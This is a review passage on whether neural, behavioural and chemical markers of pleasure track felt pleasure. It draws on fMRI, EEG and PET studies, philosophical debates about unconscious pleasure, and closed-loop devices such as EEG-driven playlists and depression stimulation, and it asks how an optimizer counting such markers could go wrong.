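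*Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* (2026) used data from three people who rated 160 odours in a scanner. Activity in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex represented pleasant and unpleasant smells on a single scale of salience, which is roughly how much a smell stands out. A strong signal there might therefore be a response to something rotten rather than a sign of pleasure.

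One specific kind of pleasure may be easier to track than pleasure in general. *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling* (2025) describes a new brain signature trained on people's ratings of how pleasant it felt when a threat they expected did not arrive. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings, measured on held-out parts of the same data and not in a separate experiment.

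### When the score changes and the rating doesn't

In *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses*, Luo, Lohrenz and colleagues (2024) applied Kragel's signature to people tasting hot sauce. Twenty-four participants liked the sauce more the hotter it tasted, and 22 liked it less. Everyone received squirts of hot sauce, mild sauce and water, and a picture of two chilli peppers appeared six seconds before each squirt. The peppers were always grey in the first run, but in the second their colours showed how hot the next squirt would be.

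Among the people who liked spice, the mild sauce produced a higher signature score than water only when they knew from the colours what was coming. Their ratings of how much they liked the flavour did not change significantly between the runs, but they rated the mild sauce as less hot when they knew what was coming.

The colours may have made the mild sauce slightly more enjoyable without changing people's ratings. Or the signature may partly measure anticipation, in which case its score could rise before anyone had enjoyed anything. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was barely significant (p = 0.044) without correction for multiple comparisons, or to the order of the runs, since the one with coloured peppers always came second. More ratings from the same people would not settle this, because the question is whether the ratings or the signature was wrong.

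People who disliked spice rated both sauces as less pleasant when the colours had warned them. In that run alone, their scores on a separate signature of pain were higher for sauce than for water. Expectation seems able to change both people's reports and their signature scores, but not always together. Luo and colleagues caution against concluding that the two groups differed, because a direct comparison was not significant.

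### From a neuron to a BOLD signal

Several steps lead to a signature's score, and something other than pleasure can affect each of them. Active neurons use more oxygen, and blood flow nearby then usually rises by about twice the percentage that oxygen use does. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen weakens the scanner's signal, and the extra fresh blood leaves less of it in the area, so the signal rises. The researcher then subtracts a baseline and applies the signature's weights to get the score.

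Blood vessels can change the BOLD signal even when neural activity barely changes. Breathing air with extra carbon dioxide, for example, widens the vessels and raises the signal across much of the brain. Neurons can also become more active with hardly any increase in blood flow.

Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, examined how often the BOLD signal and oxygen use change in opposite directions. They scanned 40 people doing mental arithmetic and an easier control task, and estimated blood flow and oxygen use as well as the BOLD signal. In areas where the BOLD signal rose, blood flow and oxygen use also rose on average, as expected, by 6.5% and 3.1%. But in about 40% of the voxels with a clear BOLD change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This happened in 31% of the voxels where the BOLD signal rose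 and 66% of those where it fell. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ten people and matched voxel sizes across scans, the overall figure was again 40%.

Brain tissue can get more oxygen by taking a larger share from the blood already passing through, and the voxels that broke the rule relied mainly on this. A standard model of the BOLD signal predicts that if oxygen use rises by 23% but blood flow by only 5%, the signal falls by about 1.3%. An observer would conclude that the area had become less active. Researchers cannot solve this by listing the unreliable voxels and ignoring them, because among the voxels whose signal rose in one task and fell in another, nearly half followed the rule in one task and broke it in the other.

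Epp and colleagues studied arithmetic and memory, and only in the cortex, so their percentages may not apply to pleasure or to deep structures such as the accumbens. Their figures for oxygen use are also estimates from MRI. However, a different method gave a similar result. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) compares the BOLD signal with the brain's glucose use, measured by PET with a radioactive tracer. During a mentally demanding task, glucose use rose in some regions where the BOLD signal was flat or falling. But *High-temporal resolution functional PET/MRI reveals coupling between human metabolic and hemodynamic brain* (2023) reports that the two signals rise and fall together during a task, more closely in some people than in others.

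Even when a rise in the BOLD signal comes from neurons, it doesn't show which ones. *Acute psilocin increased cortical activity in rat* (2026) lists three possible causes. Excitatory activity may have increased. Excitation and inhibition may have increased together, so that the area uses more energy without sending out a stronger signal. Or inhibition may have dropped, releasing the neurons it was holding back. Falls in the signal are even harder to interpret, and their origins remain unclear, according to *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* (2026).

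Scanners also average over large numbers of neurons. The voxels in the hot-sauce experiment were about 47 cubic millimetres, so one could hold the whole rat hotspot that Peciña and Berridge mapped, plus part of the cold spot. Human hotspots, if they exist, are presumably larger. But Kragel and colleagues note that rodent hotspots make up only around a tenth of the deep structures that contain them, and that ordinary fMRI blurs hotspots together with the tissue around them.

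A signature can still work as a sign of pleasure, because its weights can use any BOLD pattern that usually accompanies pleasure, including one that reflects blood flow more than neural activity. But if something changes the blood vessels, such as a drug or a different way of breathing, the score may change while neural activity and the person's feelings stay the same.

### Muscles in an EEG

EEG doesn't depend on blood flow, but the brain's signals are only millionths of a volt at the scalp, and the muscles of the forehead, jaw and neck often produce larger ones. Muscle signals overlap in frequency with brain rhythms above roughly 20 cycles per second, so someone can raise her reading for fast "gamma" activity by clenching her teeth, without any change in her brain that has to do with pleasure. Researchers can filter out muscle activity, but not always completely.

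EEG also picks up electrical activity from the muscles used in smiling. A program that learns to recognize happiness from EEG recordings may partly be learning to recognize smiles, so EEG and a camera that tracks facial expressions may not be independent markers. Locking a person's face into a grin might raise both readings, even if the person felt no pleasure. Deep structures such as the accumbens and the ventral pallidum contribute very little to the signal EEG records at the scalp.

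### A blocked receptor that looks like a pleasure

PET can measure something closer to the chemistry of "liking". Before the scan, a person is injected with a radioactive tracer, such as carfentanil, that attaches to mu opioid receptors. If the brain releases its own opioids, they compete for the same receptors and less of the tracer attaches, so researchers often treat a drop in tracer binding as a sign of opioid release. Ashok, Myers and colleagues (2021) relied on carfentanil scans for the conclusion in the title of their paper, *Acute acetate administration increases endogenous opioid levels in the human brain*.

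The evidence from pleasures is less consistent. In *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues (2025) scanned 15 women for 51 minutes while they listened to music they loved, and again without music. The women reported much more pleasure with the music. Opioids released by the brain should compete with the tracer and lower its binding, but binding was higher with the music in the ventral striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and elsewhere. Among the women, however, those who had more chills during the music had less binding in the right accumbens (a correlation of −0.52), which does fit opioid release. An optimizer that counted every drop in binding as pleasure would have scored the music below no music, even though it would have tended to give higher scores to the women who had more chills.

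*Sucrose intake lowers μ-opioid and dopamine D2/3 receptor availability in porcine brain* (2019) found that giving pigs an hour's access to sugar each day lowered the availability of opioid receptors in the accumbens and other areas. The drop could mean that the pigs' brains were releasing more opioids or that they had fewer receptors after repeated exposure, and a single PET reading doesn't distinguish the two.

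Drugs that block the receptors, such as naloxone, also lower tracer binding because they leave the tracer fewer places to attach, so the scan looks much as it would if the brain had released a lot of its own opioids. But naloxone prevents those opioids from acting, and it reduced people's pleasure in the erotic images. Giving naloxone to a ward of patients could therefore produce scans that suggested widespread pleasure, even though the patients enjoyed things no more than before, or less.

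## Can the signs of pleasure occur without the pleasure?

Scans can mislead, which is perhaps unsurprising given how many steps separate a BOLD signal from what the patient feels. Laughing, licking up something sweet and working hard for a reward can also occur without any other sign of pleasure, even though they seem much closer to it. Some patients, meanwhile, may feel pleasure without being able to show it.

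### Laughter without amusement

Some people with epilepsy have seizures that make them laugh, called gelastic seizures. A common cause is a benign growth on the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain. Many people find nothing funny during these seizures and describe the laughter as something their body does to them, though others do feel some amusement. A related problem, pathological laughter, can follow a stroke or come with multiple sclerosis or motor neurone disease. People with it may laugh uncontrollably at a dull remark or bad news while feeling embarrassed or upset.

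People who laugh without feeling amused are probably the clearest human cases of a sign of pleasure occurring without the pleasure, because they know what ordinary amusement feels like and can report that this is different. In a few other patients, electrodes have triggered both laughter and real amusement. An optimizer that counted laughs would score both groups the same.

### Taste reactions without a forebrain

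Rats cannot report whether they enjoyed something, so their "liking" reactions are harder to interpret. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren compared intact rats with rats that had lost the use of much of their brain. In the decerebrate rats, a cut had separated the brainstem from everything in front of it. The thalamic rats still had the thalamus, a relay station just in front of the brainstem, but had lost most of the brain beyond it.

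The decerebrate rats did nothing of their own accord except groom, yet their reactions to tastes were very similar to those of intact rats. The thalamic rats had more of their brain left, but they showed only the rejection that normally follows a bitter taste such as quinine. An optimizer that counted tongue movements would therefore rate a rat with only a brainstem as enjoying sugar about as much as a healthy rat, and a rat with a brainstem and a thalamus as not enjoying it at all.

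Hunger also changes the reactions of decerebrate rats. Grill and Norgren found in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness* that, after going without food, these rats accepted a taste they had rejected when full, as intact rats do. They did not show bait shyness, meaning they did not learn to avoid a food that had made them ill. Because food tastes better to the hungry, researchers often treat a change with hunger as a sign that a reaction follows pleasure and not merely the presence of sugar. If the brainstem alone can produce that change, the change is weaker evidence of a feeling than it seems.

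Whether this is a marker without experience depends on whether a brainstem can support any feeling, and the tongue movements cannot show that. Some evidence from children suggests that pleasure may need less of the brain than people assume. Berridge and Kringelbach cite a 1999 report by the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues on a six-year-old boy born with almost no brain tissue in front of the thalamus. He smiled when people spoke to him, giggled when they played with him, and reacted to people much more intensely than to his favourite toys and music. His preference for people makes a simple reflex less likely and suggests that he enjoyed their company, but smiles and giggles are the markers in question, so they cannot by themselves show that he felt pleasure.

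### Working for something one doesn't report liking

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, tested five volunteers who had previously injected heroin. Once each weekday, a volunteer could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. A light came on briefly after every 100 presses. The injection contained either a placebo or one of four doses of morphine, and its contents stayed the same for a week.

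| Injection | Volunteers who kept working for it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0 of 5 | – |
| 3.75 mg | 4 of 5 | No difference from placebo |
| 7.5 mg and 15 mg | 5 of 5 | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | 5 of 5 | They liked it and identified it as "dope" |

The volunteers reported how much they liked the drug, whether they could detect it and what they thought it was. Their reports for the lowest dose did not differ from those for the placebo. But four volunteers pressed a lever thousands of times for that dose and would not do the same for the placebo.

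Berridge and Kringelbach treat findings like this as possible evidence of "liking" that people don't notice. They could equally be evidence of "wanting", since Lamb and colleagues measured only work and reports, and neither shows whether a "liking" reaction took place. The low dose may also have felt slightly pleasant without the questionnaires detecting it, which could easily happen with five people. The experiment shows most clearly that work and reported liking can differ for the same drug. An optimizer that counted lever presses might gain little by choosing 30 mg over 3.75 mg.

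Offering people something else they want gives a better idea of how strongly a drug attracts them. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let people work for morphine or for money. When the payment rose to $2 for each completed block of work, people worked less for the lowest dose that had kept them working, but no less for the highest dose. People may press a lever for a low dose when there is little else to do, even if they don't value it much.

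In the most famous case of lever pressing, in the 1960s, Robert Heath's team implanted electrodes in the brain of a young man known as B-19, who pressed his button up to thousands of times and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the electrode gave him much pleasure, because Heath never quoted him as describing a pleasant sensation and the stimulation mainly made him want more of it. Heath's report of pleasure is some evidence against their view, though it is a doctor's summary and not the patient's own words. Their case is stronger for a woman whose doctors described her in 1986. She sometimes stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and she reported erotic feelings mixed with anxiety and extreme thirst. Electrodes that made rats eat much more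 did not increase their "liking" of the food.

### Faces that nobody saw

The morphine volunteers knew they had received an injection. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tested whether an image people didn't notice could cause an emotional reaction they didn't notice either. They showed people happy or angry faces and covered them with another image so quickly that nobody was aware of the faces. One study measured how much of a drink people poured and drank, and another measured how much they thought the drink was worth. In both, the researchers also asked people how they felt.

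Thirsty people poured and drank more after being shown hidden happy faces than after hidden angry ones, but the faces didn't change how people reported feeling. The ethicist Mackenzie Graham (2018), in *Can they Feel?*, describes a version in which people rated their mood on a ten-point scale just after the faces were shown and before they received a pitcher of fruit drink. Those shown happy faces drank roughly 50% more than those shown neutral ones, and none reported a change in mood.

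Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, take such results as evidence for unconscious "liking". The summary in Winkielman Lab's *Affect, motivation, and awareness* is more cautious and says the results suggest the possibility of an unfelt emotion. It adds that the hidden faces mainly affect behaviour relevant to what people are already motivated to do. That fits "wanting" at least as well as "liking", because a happy face may simply have made a drink more attractive to someone thirsty. People's judgements of what the drink was worth don't settle this, since people usually pay more for what they want more.

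A mood can also be too faint to move someone's rating from, say, six to seven on a ten-point scale. And even if the drinkers didn't feel their reaction to the face, they may well have enjoyed the drink. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that something pleasant can change behaviour without a noticeable feeling, and weaker evidence that an unfelt pleasure caused the change. An optimizer measuring consumption could exploit the effect whatever its cause, because flashing hidden smiles at customers would be a cheap way to sell more drinks.

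### Pleasure with no way to show it

Some patients who appear to be unconscious are aware but cannot respond. Doctors diagnose a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, when a patient is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness at the bedside. Graham cites research in which more careful, repeated examination found signs of awareness in nearly 43% of patients with this diagnosis. Other patients show no signs even then, but can follow instructions in a brain scanner. Researchers ask them to imagine playing tennis or walking around their home for 30 seconds, and then to relax. If the matching brain areas become active and then quiet when instructed, the patient must have understood. As of 2018, studies had found this response in 17–19% of patients diagnosed as vegetative.

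Graham argues that these patients can probably feel pleasure. They are aware, which removes the main reason for doubt, and the tennis task takes attention, memory and an understanding of language, which seem more demanding than enjoying something. The evidence from their brains is less direct. The region that contains the accumbens and the ventral pallidum shrinks in many patients with disorders of consciousness. But that region also helps keep people awake, so Graham suggests that patients who wake may have kept some of its capacity for "liking". He found no study that tested whether such patients can experience pleasure, although several looked for responses to pain.

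One covertly aware man had been unresponsive for 16 years, during which his family regularly took him to the cinema. An optimizer that counted smiles would have assigned the trips no value and stopped them. Graham would continue them because ignoring these patients' pleasure is a large loss if they can feel it, while a wasted film does little harm. A few patients have answered yes-or-no questions by imagining different activities, so it may be possible to ask some of them whether they enjoyed a film.

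Less extreme versions of this problem occur in depression. Most patients with depression or schizophrenia who seem to have lost the capacity for pleasure still give sugar water roughly normal ratings, according to Berridge and Kringelbach. They may enjoy a taste while tasting it but undervalue their pleasures when asked about life in general. A general questionnaire alone could therefore miss pleasures that a taste test would reveal.

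### Can someone feel a pleasure without noticing it?

The morphine volunteers and the people who saw hidden faces may have felt no pleasure, or they may have felt some without noticing it. Berridge and Kringelbach's definition does not distinguish these cases, because it counts a "liking" reaction as pleasure whether or not anyone feels it. The philosopher Ben Bramble defends a stronger version of the second possibility in *Unknown pleasures* (2019). He thinks a pleasure can be part of what it is like to be someone at a given moment even if that person is entirely unaware of it.

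Two cases are central to his argument. The philosopher Daniel Haybron describes a refrigerator that whines because of a faulty part. Its owner stops noticing the noise, but when the motor cuts out he notices a glorious silence and a headache. He realizes the noise had been spoiling his experience all along. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had a patient who lost his sense of smell after a head injury. The man had never given smell much thought, but without it his world seemed "suddenly radically poorer". He concluded that the smells of people, books and the city had been a rich background to his life, perhaps without his being conscious of them.

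Bramble uses these cases against attitudinal theories, on which a sensation is a pleasure because its subject likes or wants it. On the version Bramble considers most plausible, the subject has to want that very sensation, while it is occurring and for its own sake. But nobody can want a particular sensation to be occurring without any idea that it is there. So if people have pleasures they are entirely unaware of, they don't want those pleasures in the required way, and the theory is false.

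People sometimes discover that they are anxious only when they notice their racing heart. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recalls sincerely denying that he was angry about having to do the dishes, while his wife could see anger in his face. If she was right, a facial expression can be more accurate than a person's own report, and an optimizer that always favored reports over faces would sometimes be wrong.

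Chris Heathwood, whose theory is Bramble's main target, accepts in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure* (2017) that the refrigerator's whine was unpleasant and the smells were pleasant, but he denies that the people were entirely unaware of them. They were unaware in the sense that they didn't believe they were hearing or smelling anything, and might have denied it if asked. But they noticed when the sensation ended, and Heathwood argues that nobody can notice a change in their experience without some awareness of what it was like before. He thinks this weak awareness is enough for wanting or disliking a sensation. If the whine was spoiling the owner's experience, it must have been bothering him, and to be bothered by something is to have an attitude towards it. Heathwood doubts that a sensation was ever part of a person's experience if they wouldn't notice it ending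 even when paying attention.

Fred Feldman, the other leading defender of attitudinal theories, disputes that these cases involve unnoticed pleasure or displeasure. He divides the refrigerator story into three phases. While the owner is absorbed in his work, the noise affects his ears and nerves but isn't part of his conscious experience, so it isn't unpleasant. As the motor slows, the changing sound catches his attention and he dislikes it. Then it stops, and he may be pleased that it has. He never has an unpleasant experience that he is unaware of. For the case of the lost sense of smell, Feldman asks the reader to imagine a life whose only pleasures are smells that the person never notices. The person would not be impressed to hear that this had been a wonderful life, so Feldman doubts that the smells were pleasures.

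Bramble replies to both that the refrigerator's owner notices a pleasant feeling of relief, not the end of a sensation, and infers that something unpleasant came before it. Relief usually follows something unpleasant, so anyone who denies that the noise was unpleasant needs another explanation for the relief. Bramble also denies that whatever spoils an experience must bother the person. Against Heathwood in particular, he points out that many things may be pleasant at once, such as the colours in a room, the rustle of leaves, a patch of sun on one's arm and the background knowledge that one's family is well. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these at any moment, far too many for a person to have an attitude towards each.

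He answers that Feldman's life of unnoticed smells would be poor because it lacks every other kind of pleasure, which doesn't show that the smells add nothing. This seems right, though Feldman's example does make it hard to believe that unnoticed pleasures matter as much as noticed ones. Showing that unnoticed pleasures don't exist would take a further argument.

In *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, Fanciullo explains the relief without assuming an unnoticed pain. Someone with a project due tomorrow can be stressed for hours while absorbed in the work, yet feel nothing unpleasant until they remember how much is left. Their stress during those hours is a disposition, a readiness to feel bad as soon as they think of the deadline. The refrigerator's owner is likewise disposed to find the whine unpleasant whenever he notices it. When it stops, he feels relief because he notices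 that something he dislikes is gone, much as he might on learning that he won't miss a flight. The smells that Sacks's patient never noticed were pleasant only in the sense that he was ready to enjoy them, and he now feels real disappointment when he thinks of what he has lost. Fanciullo holds that such a disposition does nothing for a person's well-being if it never leads to a feeling.

This fits the stressed worker well, since he knows about the deadline even when he isn't thinking of it. It is less convincing for the refrigerator. On Fanciullo's account, a person is in this state if he dislikes something and believes he is getting it, even if the belief isn't on his mind. The refrigerator's owner in Haybron's example, however, had no idea there was a noise. He might still have believed from earlier experience that the refrigerator usually whines, but someone who had never noticed the whine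 could presumably feel the same relief.

### What a count of "liking" reactions is worth

The disagreement matters a lot for an optimizer that counts "liking" reactions. Suppose a hospital plays quiet music on a ward at night and can detect every "liking" reaction in its patients. It records 1,000 reactions, and the patients report enjoying the music at 600 of those moments. They report nothing at the other 400, but at 150 of these they would notice if the music stopped. If the 600 reports are accurate, the four philosophers would count different numbers of moments of pleasure.

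| View | The 400 unreported reactions | Most pleasures there could be |
|---|---|---|
| Bramble | Any of them might accompany a pleasure that the patient doesn't notice | 1,000 |
| Heathwood | Only the 150 whose ending the patient would notice could be pleasures | 750 |
| Feldman | None are pleasures | 600 |
| Fanciullo | Some may be a readiness to feel pleasure, but none are pleasures | 600 |

Heathwood's view offers the most practical check, because the hospital could switch off the music and see who notices. The check can miss cases, though. Heathwood mentions a possible person who hears the hum of the machine that keeps them conscious and so could never notice it stop, and a patient may be distracted when the music stops. On Feldman's view, the hospital should trust its patients' reports. On Fanciullo's, it could turn some of the 400 into pleasures by drawing the patients' attention to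 the music, though this might wake them. On Bramble's, the hospital has no reliable way to tell unnoticed pleasures from reactions that involve no feeling, since neither the patient's report nor the reaction is decisive.

The hidden faces are a harder case for anyone who thinks that a feeling was present. The researchers asked participants how they felt right after showing them the faces, which should have drawn their attention to any pleasant mood, but participants reported no change. Fanciullo's account gives no reason to think they had even a readiness to feel pleasure, because they could hardly want or believe anything about a face they didn't know they had seen. Bramble could reply that people often misjudge their own feelings, but that would be true of almost any experiment, so it isn't evidence that this one produced pleasure.

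If the decerebrate rats have no experience at all, then on all four views their reactions to sugar are signs of pleasure without the pleasure. This includes Bramble's view, which allows pleasures to go unnoticed but still requires them to be felt.

If Bramble is right, though, an optimizer could do good that no questionnaire would detect, by giving people better light, fresher air or pleasant smells too faint to notice. If unnoticed pleasures took far fewer resources to produce than noticed ones, it might also end up creating something like Feldman's life of unnoticed smells. Bramble has argued elsewhere that a pleasure exactly like one a person has already had adds nothing to how well their life goes overall. In that case, repeating the same faint smell would soon stop improving the person's life, while the number of "liking" reactions could keep rising.

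## What happens when a machine steers by a brain measure of pleasure?

The hospital that counts "liking" reactions is imaginary, but several laboratories have built devices that read a brain signal connected with mood or pleasure and act on it. Each device works in a closed loop, measuring the signal, changing something the person hears or receives, and measuring again. The people using them can also report how they feel, so the studies give some evidence of whether pleasure rises with the signal.

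### A playlist chosen by EEG

Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025), in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, tested a system that picks songs to give listeners chills, the goosebumps or shivers that some people get from music they love. Its earphones have an EEG electrode in each ear. Each of 24 people named three songs that had given them chills before. The researchers played each person those songs and three chosen by another participant, for 90 seconds each. Listeners pressed a key whenever they felt a chill and rated their pleasure from 0 to 100 after each song. They felt about 21 chills with their own songs and rated their pleasure 86 on average, compared with 7 chills and a rating of 57 for the other person's songs.

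The researchers used these recordings to build two models for each listener. The sound model predicts the listener's rating from a song's acoustic features. The EEG model uses four seconds of EEG to estimate the probability that the listener is hearing one of their own songs rather than someone else's. The system treats that probability as the amount of pleasure.

The system used the sound model to rank 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts and then built four playlists of seven songs each. Two were meant to increase pleasure. In one of these, the system averaged the EEG model's output after each song, converted it into a rating, and retrained the sound model as if the listener had given that rating. It then chose the next song from the top 72 of the new ranking. The other kept the original ranking throughout. The remaining two playlists, one with EEG updates and one without, were meant to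 reduce pleasure and drew songs from the bottom of the ranking.

Listeners pressed a key when they felt chills during each playlist and rated the whole playlist at the end. These reports did not affect which songs came next, so they are a separate check on the EEG.

| Playlist | Chills | Rated pleasure | EEG model's estimate, compared with the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase pleasure, with EEG | 10.5 | 69 | +0.034 |
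| Increase pleasure, sound only | 9.5 | 60 | −0.003 |
| Reduce pleasure, sound only | 6.3 | 51 | +0.020 |
| Reduce pleasure, with EEG | 4.9 | 49 | 0 |

The chills and ratings come from 20 listeners and the EEG estimates, which run from 0 to 1, from 17 of them.

### Did reading the brain help?

The EEG playlist came first on all three measures, and listeners rated it significantly higher than both playlists meant to reduce pleasure. This shows that the system can tell music a person will like from music they won't, but the sound model might be able to do that without the EEG. Comparing the top two rows isolates the effect of the EEG. The EEG estimate was clearly higher for the EEG playlist than for the sound-only one, but the differences in chills (p = 0.242) and ratings (p = 0.443) could easily be due to chance. The true difference in ratings could plausibly be anything from 4 points in favour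 of the sound-only playlist to 22 points in favour of the EEG one.

The marker rose, but the experiment was too small to show whether pleasure rose with it. Even a real difference in pleasure might not have come from the EEG, because the sound-only playlist drew on the top 432 songs in its ranking rather than the top 72. A system that played only its top-ranked songs might have done as well without EEG.

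The sound-only playlist ranked second in chills and ratings but had the lowest EEG estimate of the four. The article's text also ranks it second on the EEG measure, but the table follows the article's estimates. The differences among the lower three rows are small and could be noise. Still, an optimizer using only the EEG estimates would have chosen a playlist of songs picked to be disliked over the sound-only playlist, whose songs were picked to please.

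The EEG model reached an AUROC of 0.80 on data held back from training, but the test was easy. The researchers cut each recording into windows that overlapped by half and assigned them to training or testing at random, so most test windows shared two seconds of EEG with a training window. All the windows also came from the same six songs. A person's favourites are familiar as well as pleasant, so the model may partly have learned to recognize familiarity.

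Kondoh and colleagues excluded one listener whose EEG estimate of pleasure stayed at 0.9 or above through three playlists, because they treated this as a decoding failure. A machine without access to anyone's reports would have rated this listener the happiest in the study. They also found that the estimate fell as the playlists went on, and suggest that tiredness or changing conditions in the ear might be the cause.

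Keio University claimed in a press release, *Chill Brain-Music Interface* (2026), that the results "conclusively demonstrated" the EEG playlist's advantage over the others. The paper's statistics don't support that claim for the sound-only playlist. The paper's authors also declare that they work for VIE, the company that makes the earphones.

*A groove brain-music interface for enhancing individual experience of urge to move* applies the same design to groove, the pleasurable urge to move to music. It again used 24 listeners, two models, 7,225 songs and four playlists, and the playlist with EEG updates received the highest ratings for "urge to move". That ranking is weak evidence that the EEG updates helped, since the chill playlist also came first without clearly beating its sound-only counterpart. The target is also further from pleasure, because an urge to move is a kind of motivation.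 A system that got better at producing it might find songs that make people want to move but that they don't especially enjoy.

### Learning to raise the signal oneself

In neurofeedback, people see or hear a signal from their own brain and try to change it, so the person optimizing the signal is also the one whose pleasure is at stake. *Music-to My Brain*, a 2026 preprint, reports three double-blind studies in which a total of 80 people tried to raise an EEG marker of activity in the ventral striatum.

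The ventral striatum lies too deep for EEG to record it well, and fMRI scanners are too expensive and cumbersome for repeated training. Researchers therefore built a model that predicts the striatum's BOLD signal from EEG. According to *Development and validation of an fMRI-informed EEG model*, they trained it on simultaneous EEG and fMRI recordings from 17 people listening to pleasurable music, then tested it on 14 others. It predicted the striatum's signal better than a model built for a different brain region did, and its output changed with musical pleasure. But the output only estimates the BOLD signal, which in this region can follow wanting as well as liking.

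Syfrah's *NCT04876170* (2021) reproduces the registration of a Tel Aviv trial of this method, in which participants bring their own favourite music. They listen passively for two minutes to set a baseline for the marker, then have 90 seconds to "make the music sound better" using any mental strategy they like. Every three seconds, the system adjusts the sound quality according to how far the marker is above or below its baseline. There are six sessions of five rounds each.

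People in the sham group follow the same instructions, but the sound quality depends on the marker of the participant they are paired with. Both groups therefore hear the same amount of distortion, but only one can control it. This matters because better-sounding music is more pleasant, which might raise the marker whether or not anybody has learned anything.

In *Music-to My Brain*, people who received real feedback learned to raise the EEG marker, and in the two studies with repeated training they could also do it without feedback. Those who were better at raising it also improved more at raising the BOLD signal in the striatum during scanning. This is good evidence that they were not just creating a false signal at the electrodes, for instance by tensing their jaws.

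The preprint's abstract reports no increase in felt pleasure. It does report that, in the real feedback group, people who were better at raising the marker described themselves as more capable of pleasure. This could mean that people who enjoy things easily are better at the task, but it doesn't show that the task increased anyone's enjoyment. In the Tel Aviv registration, all three primary outcomes are brain measures, and the secondary ones are learning from rewards, motivation, and the link between success and people's general capacity for pleasure. Since both groups heard equally good sound, asking them how much they were enjoying the music would have been a clean test of whether raising the marker adds pleasure.

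*Reward System EEG–fMRI-Pattern Neurofeedback for Major Depressive Disorder with Anhedonia* comes closer to testing this. Its participants, who had depression with anhedonia (the loss of pleasure), trained on a similar marker of the reward system. Among the 34 who completed ten sessions, scores on a standard depression scale fell by an average of eight points, and anhedonia on the Snaith-Hamilton scale also decreased. But the abstract describes no sham group, and people with depression often improve with time, attention and the expectation of getting better.

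Another experiment shows that mood can improve for other reasons. Sayal, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *A novel music-based real-time fMRI neurofeedback interface modulates interhemispheric connectivity*, used music to train people to change how the two halves of their brains work together, rather than a measure of pleasure. Participants' mood still improved after the session.

### Stimulation triggered by a sign of depression

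Electrodes can change the brain more directly than music can. In 2021 the psychiatrist Katherine Scangos and her colleagues reported on one patient whose severe depression had not responded to treatment. They first placed temporary electrodes at several sites in her brain. They found that strong fast activity appeared in her amygdala when her symptoms were bad, and that stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral striatum on the right side made her feel better. They then implanted a device that detected the amygdala activity and delivered a few seconds of current to that site on the right side whenever it appeared. Her symptoms eased.

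*The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* contrasts this with conventional deep brain stimulation, which runs continuously. It also notes that the brain pattern of a depressed state can vary widely between people, so doctors have to find each patient's own.

The researchers relied on the patient's reports of her symptoms when they first matched them to recordings, and on clinical ratings of her depression afterwards. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found only five studies of such systems for psychiatric conditions between 2021 and 2024, with one to five patients each, and only one concerned depression. All five looked for biomarkers by recording patients in different symptomatic states. The overview separates three ways of judging success: clinical scores or a clinician's assessment,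 a change in the biomarker itself, and physiological changes in response to the treatment. A clinician can notice that the patient hasn't improved even though the biomarker has.

Later work has looked for better signals. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes three patients with severe depression whom Sameer Sheth's laboratory monitored for nine days, comparing brain recordings with frequent self-reports. Depression was milder when the prefrontal cortex showed less slow activity and more fast activity. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports on 26 patients treated by Valerie Voon's team and their collaborators. A slow rhythm called theta, recorded in a small structure near the accumbens, was associated with both symptoms of depression and passing anxiety. A device that lowered theta might therefore make a patient calmer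 without increasing her pleasure.

One patient's recovery is also weak evidence that the stimulation worked. Early studies of continuous stimulation for depression were encouraging too, but according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, two large trials stopped early when interim analyses found no significant difference between active stimulation and control.

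Closed-loop stimulation has a much stronger record in epilepsy, where an implant detects abnormal electrical activity and delivers a pulse to stop the seizure. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* gives a median reduction in seizures of around 75% by the ninth year. The abnormal activity is a large part of what a seizure is, so suppressing it does most of what the patient wants. Fast activity in the amygdala is not obviously a large part of what despair is.

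### Weak and strong searches

None of these devices searches very hard. The chill interface chooses six songs from a list of chart hits. People doing neurofeedback have only their own thoughts to work with. Scangos's device uses the biomarker to trigger a dose that her team has already chosen, in a place they chose because stimulation there made the patient feel better. It does not look for whatever would push the biomarker lowest.

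A weak search can get good results from a flawed measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a song can add up to 20 points to a listener's EEG score by being enjoyable, and up to 2 points by having a beat that the brain's rhythms follow. The most enjoyable song in the charts scores at least 20. The highest-scoring song must therefore get at least 18 points from enjoyment, so a system that plays it will choose a song nearly as enjoyable as the best one.

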